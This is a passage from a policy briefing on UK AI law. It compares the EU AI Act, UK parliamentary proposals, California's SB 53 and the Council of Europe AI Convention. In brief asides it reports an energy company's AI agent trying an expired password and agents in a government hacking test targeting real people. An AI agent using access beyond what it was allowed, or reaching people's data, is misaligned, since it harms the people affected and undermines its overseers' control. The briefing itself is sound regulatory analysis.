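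The amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. National regulators remain responsible for a CV scanner that an independent firm builds on OpenAI's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

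## How closely would a UK law match the EU rules?

"Aligning" a UK law with the EU's AI Act could mean any of four things. Parliament could copy the Act's text, write its own rules that place the same requirements on companies, accept the tests and documents that companies prepare for the EU, or promise to follow the EU whenever it changes its rules. Each would need different legislation, and some would save companies far more work than others.

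### Four meanings of alignment

The simplest bill to draft would copy the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models almost word for word, but Parliament would have to give a British body the AI Office's powers, since AISI has none of them. The two laws might still work differently in practice, as the UK's and the EU's very similar data protection laws have.

Parliament could instead set equivalent duties in its own words. For example, a UK act might require developers to report the theft of a model within five days, the deadline in the EU's Code of Practice. A company that met one deadline would meet the other, even if the forms looked different. Parliament would not need the EU's agreement and could leave out rules it disliked. But someone would have to judge whether the duties were equivalent, and UK law has no definition of systemic risk to compare with the one in the AI Act. Rough (2026)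 notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Until Parliament defines the harms, as the Business Committee wants, nobody can tell whether the two laws guard against the same ones.

Mutual acceptance would save companies the most work. A British regulator would accept the safety report that a developer had already written for the AI Office, and the AI Office would accept AISI's test results. Parliament would have to let the regulator rely on foreign documents, and ministers would have to negotiate an agreement with the EU. Britain could accept reports written for the AI Office without an agreement. It already accepts the EU's CE safety mark on many products, such as toys and machinery, although the EU does not accept the British mark.

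Sharing test results is harder than sharing documents, because AISI's agreements with developers limit what it may disclose. AISI would need the companies' consent or a legal power to send its results to the EU. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to promote international standards for safety tools and methods. Such standards would help, because a regulator is more likely to trust a foreign test if it would have run the same test itself.

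A standing commitment to follow EU changes, often called dynamic alignment, would bind the UK most tightly. In May 2025 the UK and the EU agreed to negotiate a food and plant-health deal on this basis, with the EU's Court of Justice as the final authority on EU law. To do the same for AI, Parliament would probably have to let ministers copy EU changes through secondary legislation, because passing a new act for each change would take too long. The EU's latest amendments to the AI Act, for example, took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after they were published.

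The Human Rights Committee comes closer than the other committee to asking for alignment. Rijo quotes its view that the AI Act may be "a useful point of departure" for deciding what checks companies should carry out, with provisions tailored to the UK. The committee is describing duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, and only for part of the UK law.

### The AI Act and the UK proposals side by side

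There is no government bill to examine, so the table below compares the AI Act with the best substitutes, which are the two committees' reports and the AI clause in the Cyber Bill. Only the AI Act is in force. "Unknown" marks a point that the committees' summaries or ministers' statements leave open.

| | AI Act | Business Committee | Human Rights Committee | Cyber Bill clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
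| **Models covered** | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Frontier models; definition unknown | AI systems and models of any size, with duties that increase with the risk | AI agents that regulated organisations use |
| **Assessment before release** | Provider assesses systemic-risk models itself and needs no permission | Developer must provide evidence of safety | Approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights | None for models; regulations could require tests before an organisation uses an agent |
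| **Independent testing** | AI Office can evaluate models; code signatories promise outside evaluators, with exceptions | Legal right of access to models, and independent checks on safety claims | Unknown | Possible under regulations; details unknown |
| **Internal use by developers** | Disputed, because of the research exemption | Controls on training, internal use and containment | Due diligence from the design stage for high-risk systems | Only if the developer is itself a regulated organisation |
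| **Incident reports** | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Compulsory; deadline unknown | Unknown | Likely to include near misses; details unknown |
| **Power to stop** | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Power to restrict or halt deployment; holder unknown | Regulator could take a system off the market | Unknown |
| **Open weights** | Less paperwork for open models, except those with systemic risk | Stronger safeguards before release; details unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
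| **Bans on uses** | Several, including social scoring | Criminal penalties for misusing models; list unknown | Subliminal techniques, emotion inference, inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data, and developing very powerful AI that risks very serious harm | None announced |
| **Penalties** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for model providers; up to 7% or €35 million for banned uses | Unknown | Strong sanctions; amounts unknown | Unknown for the clause; up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover elsewhere in the bill |

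### Where the proposals go further than EU law

The Business Committee wants controls on training and internal use before a model's release, with containment that a regulator can enforce. This goes well beyond settled EU law. A clear UK rule on pre-release work would avoid the EU's dispute over the research exemption.

The committees would also ask for more before a product goes on sale. An EU provider sends the AI Office its safety report and can launch without waiting for a reply, whereas the Business Committee would make the developer show first that the model was safe enough. The Human Rights Committee's plan for high-risk systems differs from EU law in a similar way. When the EU's rules on recruitment software start to apply, the firm that sells the CV scanner will be able to check its own product and declare that it complies, but under the committee's plan it would need someone else's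 approval.

The Human Rights Committee's proposed bans differ from the AI Act's partly in scope. The AI Act bans the untargeted collection of face photographs from the internet to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview built its service. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The committee proposes a ban on emotion inference without limiting it to those places. Its ban might also cover a shop that scanned customers' faces for signs of annoyance, though a public consultation would settle the list of banned uses. EU law has no equivalent to the committee's proposed ban on developing superintelligence.

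The Cyber Bill clause could cover more near misses than the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The electricity company's agent harmed nobody when it tried an expired password, so the Act would probably not require a report, but regulations under the clause could.

### Where they fall short

In most other respects the clause requires much less than the AI Act, because it mainly concerns organisations that use AI agents, not the developers of models. The Cyber Bill as a whole updates security rules that Britain adopted as an EU member, so the caption to Smith's article in UnHerd fairly describes the UK as "following in the EU's regulatory footsteps". But the clause itself has little in common with the EU's rules for AI models.

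A frontier law based on the Business Committee's ten gaps would also leave out some ordinary EU duties. None of the gaps concerns copyright, a public summary of training content, or information for companies that build on a model. If a language model is on sale in the EU, a software firm in Dublin that builds on it has a right to documents on the model's weaknesses, while a firm in Leeds with only British customers would have to rely on its contract. The Human Rights Committee's transparency duties might make up for this, because they would apply to everyone involved in making and using an AI system.

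### British companies that sell in the EU

Many British companies have to follow the AI Act whatever Parliament decides, because they sell AI systems in the EU. The Act also applies to some companies outside the EU when their systems' results are used in the EU. A Leeds firm that sells a CV scanner to a retailer in Dublin is a provider under the Act. If a supermarket's head office in Manchester runs the scanner on applicants for a shop in Cork, the Act probably applies to the supermarket as a deployer.

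Matching the AI Act's text would not improve access to the EU market, although supporters of alignment often mention that access. The Leeds firm can already sell in Dublin if it complies with EU law. Because the UK would still be outside the EU, the firm would still need a representative there once the duties on its scanner apply. Where the Act requires an outside body to check a product, that body would still have to be in the EU or in a country that has an agreement with the EU.

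The Leeds firm would gain from alignment if it could use the same documents for its British and Irish customers. A firm with only British customers would take on new duties with no export benefit.

### Does the AI Act apply in Northern Ireland?

Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods so that trucks can cross the Irish border without checks. The Windsor Framework, part of the UK's Brexit arrangements with the EU, lists those rules in Annex 2. The AI Act is not on the list, and almost none of it applies in Northern Ireland.

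The UK Government (2024) explained why in a memorandum published shortly after the EU adopted the Act. Some of the Act's articles amend older EU laws that already apply in Northern Ireland, and such amendments normally apply there too. The rest is new law, which could apply there only if the UK and the EU agreed in the Joint Committee, the body that manages the withdrawal agreement.

Irish Legal News reported in *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK* that the European Commission had formally proposed adding the AI Act to Annex 2. On 29 April 2025, the Withdrawal Agreement Joint Committee's *Decision No 3/2025* (2025) added two other EU laws to the annex. The next day Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament that the AI Act was complex and needed "further dialogue and consideration", according to Westminster Brief. That November, Kanishka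 Narayan confirmed that adding the Act would still need the Joint Committee's agreement, Westminster Brief also reports.

The position was the same in August 2026, when a Northern Ireland Assembly committee examined the EU's latest AI amendments. The Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that the changes to the AI Act do not apply in Northern Ireland. Only one article of the regulation applies there, and it amends the EU's machinery law.

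That article obliges the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Suppose a factory in County Tyrone makes a rock crusher with an AI camera that stops the machine when a worker gets too close. The factory would probably have to meet the new requirements, even though the AI Act does not apply in Northern Ireland. The UK Government (2026) said in a letter to the committee that the change would simplify the framework for such machines.

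Under the "Stormont Brake", 30 Assembly members from at least two parties can ask the UK government to block a change of this kind, but only if it differs significantly from the old law and would have a significant, lasting effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland. The committee concluded that the machinery change met neither condition. Nobody had answered its public survey, and the only response to its consultation was an email from the data protection regulator.

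The AI Act's amendments to older laws have had similarly little effect. The Department for Transport expected one of them, Article 105 on ships' equipment, to have "little - if any - practical effect" in Northern Ireland. A body in Belfast that approves equipment for EU ships would have to take account of it, but equipment for British ships would not change.

The supermarket can therefore use its CV scanner in Belfast under much the same AI rules as in Leeds. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Irish Legal News that adding the AI Act to the list would be "arguably more symbolic than strictly necessary" for business, because companies that plan to sell AI products in the EU must comply anyway. He is right about exporters, but a Belfast firm with only local customers would face new duties.

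A UK law that matched the AI Act could make it easier to apply the Act in Northern Ireland. Ministers must normally get the Assembly's cross-community support before they agree to apply a new EU law there. According to the Windsor Framework Democratic Scrutiny Committee, one exception is a law that would not create a new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and Great Britain. If Great Britain already had equivalent rules, ministers could argue that applying the AI Act would not create such a border.

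### What the UK and the EU have said to each other

Ministers have said little in public about what they want from the EU on AI. In almost identical answers less than seven months apart, Clark and Narayan said the UK would discuss "respective" regulatory approaches with the EU and other partners, but neither offered to match any part of the AI Act.

Asked whether the UK would accept the EU's proposal to apply its AI Act to Northern Ireland, a government spokesperson spoke about the economic growth that AI would bring and did not answer, according to Irish Legal News' *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act to Northern Ireland*. The proposal remains the EU's most specific public request to Britain on AI.

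### The case for matching the EU

The strongest practical argument for matching the EU rules is that the largest developers are already doing the work this would require. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code, which commits them to writing reports for the AI Office. A UK law requiring them to send the same reports to a British regulator would create little extra work for them, and it would give the regulator information that AISI now has to ask for.

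Britain would also have more influence over large companies if it made the same demands as the EU. A developer that rejected a rule common to both would risk losing access to a combined market of about 520 million people. This works only if the two regulators act together, because Britain would be negotiating alone again if the EU settled its dispute with a company.

Narayan told MPs in October that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, far more than the EU's evaluation unit had when enforcement began, but the EU has legal powers that AISI lacks. AISI could help the AI Office interpret a difficult test and, if EU confidentiality rules allowed, the AI Office could share evidence it had legally compelled a company to provide.

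### The case against matching the EU

The EU's rules are still changing. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties six months after it decided that standards and guidance were ready. The European Parliament's negotiators wanted fixed dates, and the final law has them. A British company preparing for August 2026 therefore faced a fixed date, then a possible open-ended one, then a different fixed date, all within about eight months.

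This argument against copying EU rules applies more to those on high-risk systems than to those on general-purpose models, which have been more stable. A narrow frontier law could match the EU's duties on model providers without taking on the uncertainty about recruitment or welfare software. The Human Rights Committee's broader bill would be more affected by that uncertainty.

Britain also has no vote on EU law. It elects no members of the European Parliament, and its ministers do not sit in the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws. Under the planned food deal, the EU would consult Britain while drafting rules but would not let it vote on them. The lack of a vote matters most if Britain commits to following EU rules as they change, because it would have to accept changes it had opposed. If the UK Parliament only copied the present text, it could decide whether to follow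 each later change.

Some politicians also think that EU regulation has harmed innovation. In the June 2026 debate, a peer who wanted AI legislation said that the UK feared slowing growth and pointed to Europe, "where regulation has damaged innovation", according to Parallel Parliament. The peer added that regulation need not conflict with growth. The evidence that the AI Act has reduced access to new models is weak.

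The reaction in Washington could be a bigger problem. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. The following month Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement that included cooperation between their AI institutes. By December the United States had suspended it in a wider trade dispute that included Britain's digital services tax and food standards. A British law that copied the AI Act could become part of a similar dispute, even if companies found it easy to follow.

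The US has since become less hostile to some rules. When Andy Burnham presented his four principles to MPs, he called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and credited the word "guardrails" to Trump.

According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham also said that some people in the AI companies now wanted governments to intervene. Trump's AI task force has said that developers must report security incidents. A British reporting duty like the EU's would therefore be easier to defend in Washington than a law adopting the whole AI Act.

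### Matching American rules instead

Parliament could model a UK law on American rules, since most leading developers outside China are American. The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so the main example is SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU would presume that the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example posed a systemic risk, but SB 53 would not apply to it. A UK law with SB 53's threshold would therefore cover fewer models than the EU's systemic-risk rules.

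SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the AI Act's maximum for a large company.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. Large developers must regularly send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A UK law based on SB 53 would therefore meet part of the Business Committee's demand for oversight before release, but not the demand for a power to stop a model, because SB 53 contains no such power.

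The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add such a power for emergencies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit. That audit resembles the independent verification that the Business Committee wants.

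Anthropic has circulated a different draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Parliament copied that test, ministers might be unable to stop a model that helped criminals break into hospital networks, because a court might consider the danger serious but not catastrophic, or not yet imminent. The Business Committee's proposed power appears to be broader.

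American rules may change as much as European ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, though the company said the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act would override state law on three functions but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. If Congress passed either, a UK act modelled on California's SB 53 might match a law that no longer fully applied there.

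Parliament does not have to choose between the EU's rules and California's for every duty. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports that a developer makes under a federal rule, if that rule is at least as strict as the state's own. A UK act could similarly let a regulator accept a report written for the AI Office or for California. The deadlines would still differ. If thieves stole a model, the company could not wait 15 days to write one report for everyone, because the EU's code allows only five.

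## The Council of Europe AI treaty and what the UK needs to ratify it

The UK signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Ratification would commit the UK to ensuring that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would not necessarily require an AI Bill. The Convention places its duties on governments, which can meet many of them through existing laws, and it gives them more freedom in how they apply it to private companies than to public bodies.

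The Convention has no special rules for frontier models, and it is separate from the global agreement on AI that the Business Committee wants.

### What the Convention asks of a government

Most of the main duties in the Convention require each party (a state that has ratified it, or the EU) to "adopt or maintain" measures (Council of Europe, 2024). The word "maintain" lets a government rely on existing law. The explanatory report to the Convention confirms that new and existing measures "may be equally sufficient", and that they can include guidance, court decisions and administrative practice as well as acts of Parliament (Council of Europe, 2024).

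The measures have to put seven principles into effect: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The safe innovation principle encourages governments to set up controlled environments for testing AI, much like the sandboxes in the Regulating for Growth Bill.

Suppose benefits software wrongly flags a woman for possible fraud, and an official stops her payments. If the UK had ratified the treaty, it would have needed measures to identify and reduce the risks to claimants before the department used the software, including testing "where appropriate". Officials would have to keep monitoring and documenting the risks and, in suitable cases, consider the views of the people affected. The government would also have to assess whether some uses of AI needed a ban, but it could conclude that none did.

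The Convention's article on remedies would apply once the software had flagged her. The UK would need measures to give her enough information to contest the decision and an effective way to complain to a competent authority. This covers decisions that an AI system "substantially informed", so the department could not avoid it by arguing that an official had stopped the payments. But the article applies only as far as the UK's other international obligations already require a remedy, and any remedy has to be consistent with the domestic legal system.

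She could not sue the department for breaching the Convention, because British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has put it into domestic law. She would need a claim under an existing law, such as the Human Rights Act.

Each party must also have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have ratified, on what it has done. The conference can make recommendations, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A government that did very little might be embarrassed in front of the others, but the treaty sets no fines or other penalties.

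### Public bodies, companies and the exemptions

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. If the benefits department hired a contractor to run its fraud software, the Convention would cover the contractor's work as fully as the department's own.

Governments can choose how to apply the principles only to private companies that are not working for the state. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, seems to have misread this rule in October 2024. He told the Lords that the choice extended to companies working for the state, and asked what this meant for firms that supply facial recognition to the police (Hansard, 2024). A firm that scans faces for a police force under contract would come under the full duties. It is less certain whether a firm that only sells the software would, although the explanatory report mentions public procurement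 among the activities covered.

For all other private companies, such as the supermarket with the CV scanner, a government must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to these companies, or take "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures are one way to meet this duty. The UK could therefore try to meet it partly through guidance for employers on recruitment software, with no penalty for employers that ignored it.

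However, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, as it states in its opening pages. Another party could argue that guidance most employers ignored did not really address the risk.

The Convention does not cover national defence. A government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the Convention applies to ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake, and to "dual use" systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. The UK could exempt MI5's use of a program to look for terrorists, but the Convention would apply if a council used the same program to look for benefit fraud.

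Research on AI systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That limit might cover more accidents than the AI Act's exception for testing in real-world conditions, because it depends on what a test could do rather than where the developer meant it to happen. In AISI's hacking test in July, for example, agents targeted real people. AISI is part of the government, so the full duties would have applied if the UK had been a party and the Convention had been in force. The research exemption would probably not have covered the test, since agents with internet access could obviously reach people's private data. The government might have relied on the national security exemption instead, but it would have had to explain how the test protected national security.

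### How the negotiations weakened the duties on companies

Early drafts were stricter on private companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the drafts that negotiators published between 2022 and 2024. The first, from June 2022, applied to AI activities carried out by "public or private actors". It had separate terms for the providers, users and subjects of AI systems, so it could address companies directly.

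It also gave individuals specific rights, including the right to access records about them, to have a human review, and to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The woman in Hull would have found a right to human review much easier to understand and use than a government's duty to adopt measures on remedies.

The July 2023 draft removed the direct regulation of companies, the three terms and most of these rights. The final text keeps a weaker version of the right to know. Governments must "seek to ensure" that people are told they are dealing with AI, "as appropriate for the context".

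Lord Browne said the treaty leaves a choice over private companies because the United States, which took part in the negotiations as an observer, insisted on it. Civil society groups also complained about American influence. Stoyanova is more cautious, because the Council of Europe keeps governments' negotiating positions confidential, so it is difficult to document which state asked for what. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies.

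The treaty is flexible partly because an expert committee suggested a framework convention in 2020, which sets broad principles and leaves states to decide how to carry them out. The committee thought that detailed duties might be premature, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that more states would join a flexible treaty. The last prediction has been only partly right so far, since many states have signed but none has ratified.

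Stoyanova does not think the abstract wording makes the obligations weak. She argues that governments must regulate private companies to some extent whichever option they declare, and she finds the two options hard to tell apart. She also expects the principles to help develop human rights law more generally. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and British courts must take its judgments into account. The AI treaty could therefore affect British cases in time, even though nobody can sue under it directly.

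### Who has joined

Twenty states and the EU had signed the Convention by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe also lists the EU as the only party.

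The Convention is therefore not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. The Convention still needs four more ratifications, and would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the four came on 15 January 2027, for example, it would enter into force on 1 May.

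None of the EU's 27 countries has signed the treaty separately. Unless some do, the three Council of Europe member states that must ratify it before it enters into force will have to come from outside the EU. The UK is the largest such state to have signed. Its ratification would count as one of the three, but would not bring the treaty into force alone.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) began the EU's ratification in June 2025. MEPs consented on 11 March 2026 through the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

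When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies through the AI Act, supported by other EU laws. Norway has also promised to apply them to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU's choice is more demanding, but some of the rules it relies on are delayed. The AI Act's main duties on recruitment software do not start until December 2027, so the Convention could be in force for months before those duties protect a job applicant in Dublin.

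The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* warned that it might never do so, because the US constitution makes ratification difficult. A treaty normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The Trump administration has shown little interest in the AI treaty, and in September 2025 one of its officials told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. If Lord Browne is right about the negotiations, other countries accepted weaker duties on companies to suit the United States, which may never be bound by the treaty.

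### How the UK would ratify

Ministers decide whether to ratify a treaty. Parliament cannot amend it, but can delay or stop ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay the treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days. If the Commons votes against it, ministers cannot ratify for another 21 sitting days, and the Commons can extend the delay by voting against it again. If only the Lords object, ministers can go ahead after explaining why.

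Parliament does not sit every day, so 21 sitting days usually last more than four weeks, but that is still a short time to examine a treaty that affects most of government. A speaker in Hansard's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* complained that ministers seldom extend the period, even when they accept that public interest is high and there is no urgency. The Human Rights Committee can recommend more time, a debate or rejection, according to the UK Parliament's procedural guide entry *Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) recommended the treaty should be ratified*.

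The government normally changes domestic law before it ratifies, so that the UK is not in breach from the first day. Officials would therefore have to check whether existing law meets each treaty duty. If it did not, ministers could ask Parliament for a new act, amend existing rules through secondary legislation or, where the treaty allows it, issue guidance.

The UK would also have to declare how it would deal with private companies when it ratifies, because it did not do so when it signed. Ministers could choose a modest way of meeting individual duties such as remedies or oversight, but they could not opt out of them, because the treaty's only permitted reservation is for federal states.

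### Ministers' view that existing law is enough

When the UK signed the Convention, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would "further enhance protections" for people's rights once in force, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

Six weeks later Lord Vallance, a technology minister, told the Lords that the Convention "does not introduce new human rights" and that implementing it need not add red tape. Hansard records that Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether Labour's promised AI Bill would implement it. Vallance replied that the bill was "a different proposition". He expected the bill to apply only to a few companies at the forefront of AI, while the Convention would go through the usual treaty process. The government therefore did not plan to use its frontier AI law to ratify the Convention.

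Peers and MPs have kept asking about the government's plan for ratifying the treaty. A speaker raised it in March 2025 (Hansard, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025). In February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked for a ratification date. Lord Leong, replying for the government, described its work with the G7, the United Nations and other bodies but gave no date (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

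Kanishka Narayan gave the fullest answer later that month. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the Convention into effect, and attributed the delay to the amount of work needed. When Sir Desmond Swayne asked how the government would cover private companies, Narayan said officials were still working out how to fit the Convention to a system based on sector regulators. He called extending it to all private companies "still an open question".

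In March, Baroness Lloyd wrote that the UK would implement the Convention through "our existing human rights framework and sector-led regulation", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Digital Technology* (2026). Clement-Jones raised the issue again on 23 June, reminding her that the government had said "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification. She replied that the Convention is flexible and lets states rely on sector regulators, according to Westminster Brief. She did not give a date or name any law that the government would enhance.

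Lloyd described the treaty accurately, but ratification should not need an extensive programme of work if existing law already met every duty in it. Either officials have found gaps that ministers have not described, or the treaty has been a low priority, and Narayan's evidence fits both explanations.

### The case that existing law falls short

Several of the Human Rights Committee's witnesses disagreed with ministers about existing law. They argued that the UK's "deregulatory" approach would not protect people from harms that AI can quickly spread to many people, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. ECNL asked the UK to ratify the Convention quickly. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* cited the Convention and the AI Act in support of new legislation. It proposed reversing the burden of proof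 in some discrimination cases, so that an organisation might have to show that its algorithm had not discriminated.

Ellen Lefley identified the clearest gap, which is that the right to information does not cover decisions where software only advises a human, although the Convention does. The woman in Hull may therefore be unable to find out that a flag led to her losing her payments, though the department would have to tell her if the UK properly implemented the article on remedies.

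Narayan's own evidence revealed another weakness when Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. The main example he could think of was the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. He said most other regulators check a system's compliance after its release. The Convention calls for testing before first use only "where appropriate", so rarely requiring it may not be a breach, but the UK would need to explain why testing was so rarely appropriate.

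Chakrabarti also pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Narayan replied that equality law covers private employers. That would help a job applicant if the CV scanner rejected her because of her sex, but not if it rejected her because it misread her CV. Narayan accepted that the Online Safety Act might have a gap for some AI chatbots, and said the government had asked Parliament for powers to close it.

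### Three ways of meeting the duties

The table compares the Convention's main duties with existing law and two possible new laws. The frontier-only law would give the government powers over testing, release and incident reports for the most capable models, but would not include the Business Committee's wider proposals on redress and digital rights. The rights-based law is the one the Human Rights Committee described.

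| Convention duty | Existing law | Frontier-only law | Rights-based law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human rights in public bodies' use of AI** | Human Rights Act applies | Adds little | Prior approval and checks for high-risk systems |
| **Equality and privacy** | Equality and data protection laws apply | Adds little | Adds duties on developers |
| **Telling people about AI** | Partial; weaker when software only advises a human | Informs the government about models, not individuals about decisions | Disclosure when AI significantly affects people |
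| **Complaints and remedies** | Partial; depends on the sector and the type of harm | None for most individuals | Complaints to a new regulator; right to compensation not settled |
| **Managing risk** | Assessments for risky uses of personal data; most other checks come after release | Strong for frontier models, absent for other systems | Due diligence for high-risk systems of any size |
| **Private companies** | Sector rules, with gaps | A handful of developers | Companies throughout the supply chain |
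| **Independent oversight** | Several regulators with uneven powers and resources | Covers frontier developers only | Single AI regulator |

A frontier-only law would help most with managing risk. For instance, it might require developers to test whether a model could help someone manipulate an election, which would help the UK meet the Convention's duty to protect democratic processes. Limits on a model's ability to break into computers would also help protect people's privacy.

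But the law would not help the woman in Hull if the department used a small statistical program, which no frontier law would cover. It would help the supermarket's cashier only slightly. Her till software runs on a general-purpose model, which a regulator might have tested for dangerous capabilities, but those tests would not have shown that the software left out her work on the returns desk. Parliament could therefore pass a frontier law without bringing the UK closer to meeting most of the Convention's duties.

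Ministers therefore could not present a frontier law as the main step towards ratification. This is not an argument against such a law, which has a different purpose.

### Could the UK ratify without an AI Bill?

Legally, the UK could probably ratify the treaty without an AI Bill. It would still have to fill some gaps, but most of the possible measures for doing so are fairly small.

Ministers could choose "other appropriate measures" for private companies, as Ukraine did. They could give the oversight role to existing bodies, such as the data protection regulator and the human rights commissions, and pay for the extra staff. Government departments could adopt a policy of telling people whenever software had substantially informed a decision about them. Parliament could also add a right to that information through an amendment to data protection law, which would be much shorter than an AI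 Bill.

Oversight would be the hardest duty to meet in this way. The Convention requires overseers to have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". That is difficult in recruitment and benefits, where Michael Birtwistle found no competent regulator. The Human Rights Committee also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The data protection regulator can examine how the benefits department handled the woman's personal data, but not every reason why its decision was unfair. If no existing body could look at the whole problem, money and guidance would not be enough, and Parliament would have to give one of the existing bodies new powers. Lord Holmes's AI Authority, which would look for gaps between regulators, would be one way to do this without adopting the committee's whole bill.

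The UK could also ratify first and fix the gaps slowly, since no court would punish it under the treaty. It would be taking a legal risk, and it would have to account for its progress in its report two years later. Campaigners might still prefer this to waiting, because they could use the report to press ministers. But ratifying this way could also let ministers claim that the UK had met its international duties on AI when little had changed for people like the woman in Hull.

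The Human Rights Committee's bill would meet the Convention's duties much more fully, but would go well beyond what ratification requires. The Convention does not oblige the UK to create a single regulator, ban emotion inference or require prior approval for high-risk systems. Those proposals have to be justified by weighing the harm they would prevent against their cost.

### Why meeting the Convention would not mean meeting the AI Act

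The AI Act applies directly to companies, while the Convention applies to governments. This is the main reason the two are not interchangeable, even though the EU has decided to use the Act to carry out the Convention. The Act sets out what documents a developer must write, when it must report an incident and how large a fine it could face. The Convention contains none of this, and it has no compute threshold or list of high-risk uses.

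Stoyanova contrasts the Convention with the AI Act, which has its origins in product safety law. The AI Act sorts systems into categories and attaches duties to each, whereas the Convention requires governments to vary their measures with the severity and likelihood of harm. Two governments could therefore comply with the Convention while setting different rules for the same CV scanner.

The AI Act also imposes duties that the Convention does not mention, such as publishing a summary of a model's training content. But if the UK copied only the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, it could miss matters that the Convention covers. For example, that chapter would not give the woman in Hull a way to complain about a benefits decision.

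The Convention lets EU countries apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, but ratifying it would not make the UK part of that arrangement. The Leeds firm that sells its CV scanner in Dublin would still have to comply with the AI Act. A British regulator's finding that the firm respected the Convention's principles might reassure the Irish retailer, but Irish regulators would not have to accept it as proof that the scanner complied with EU law.
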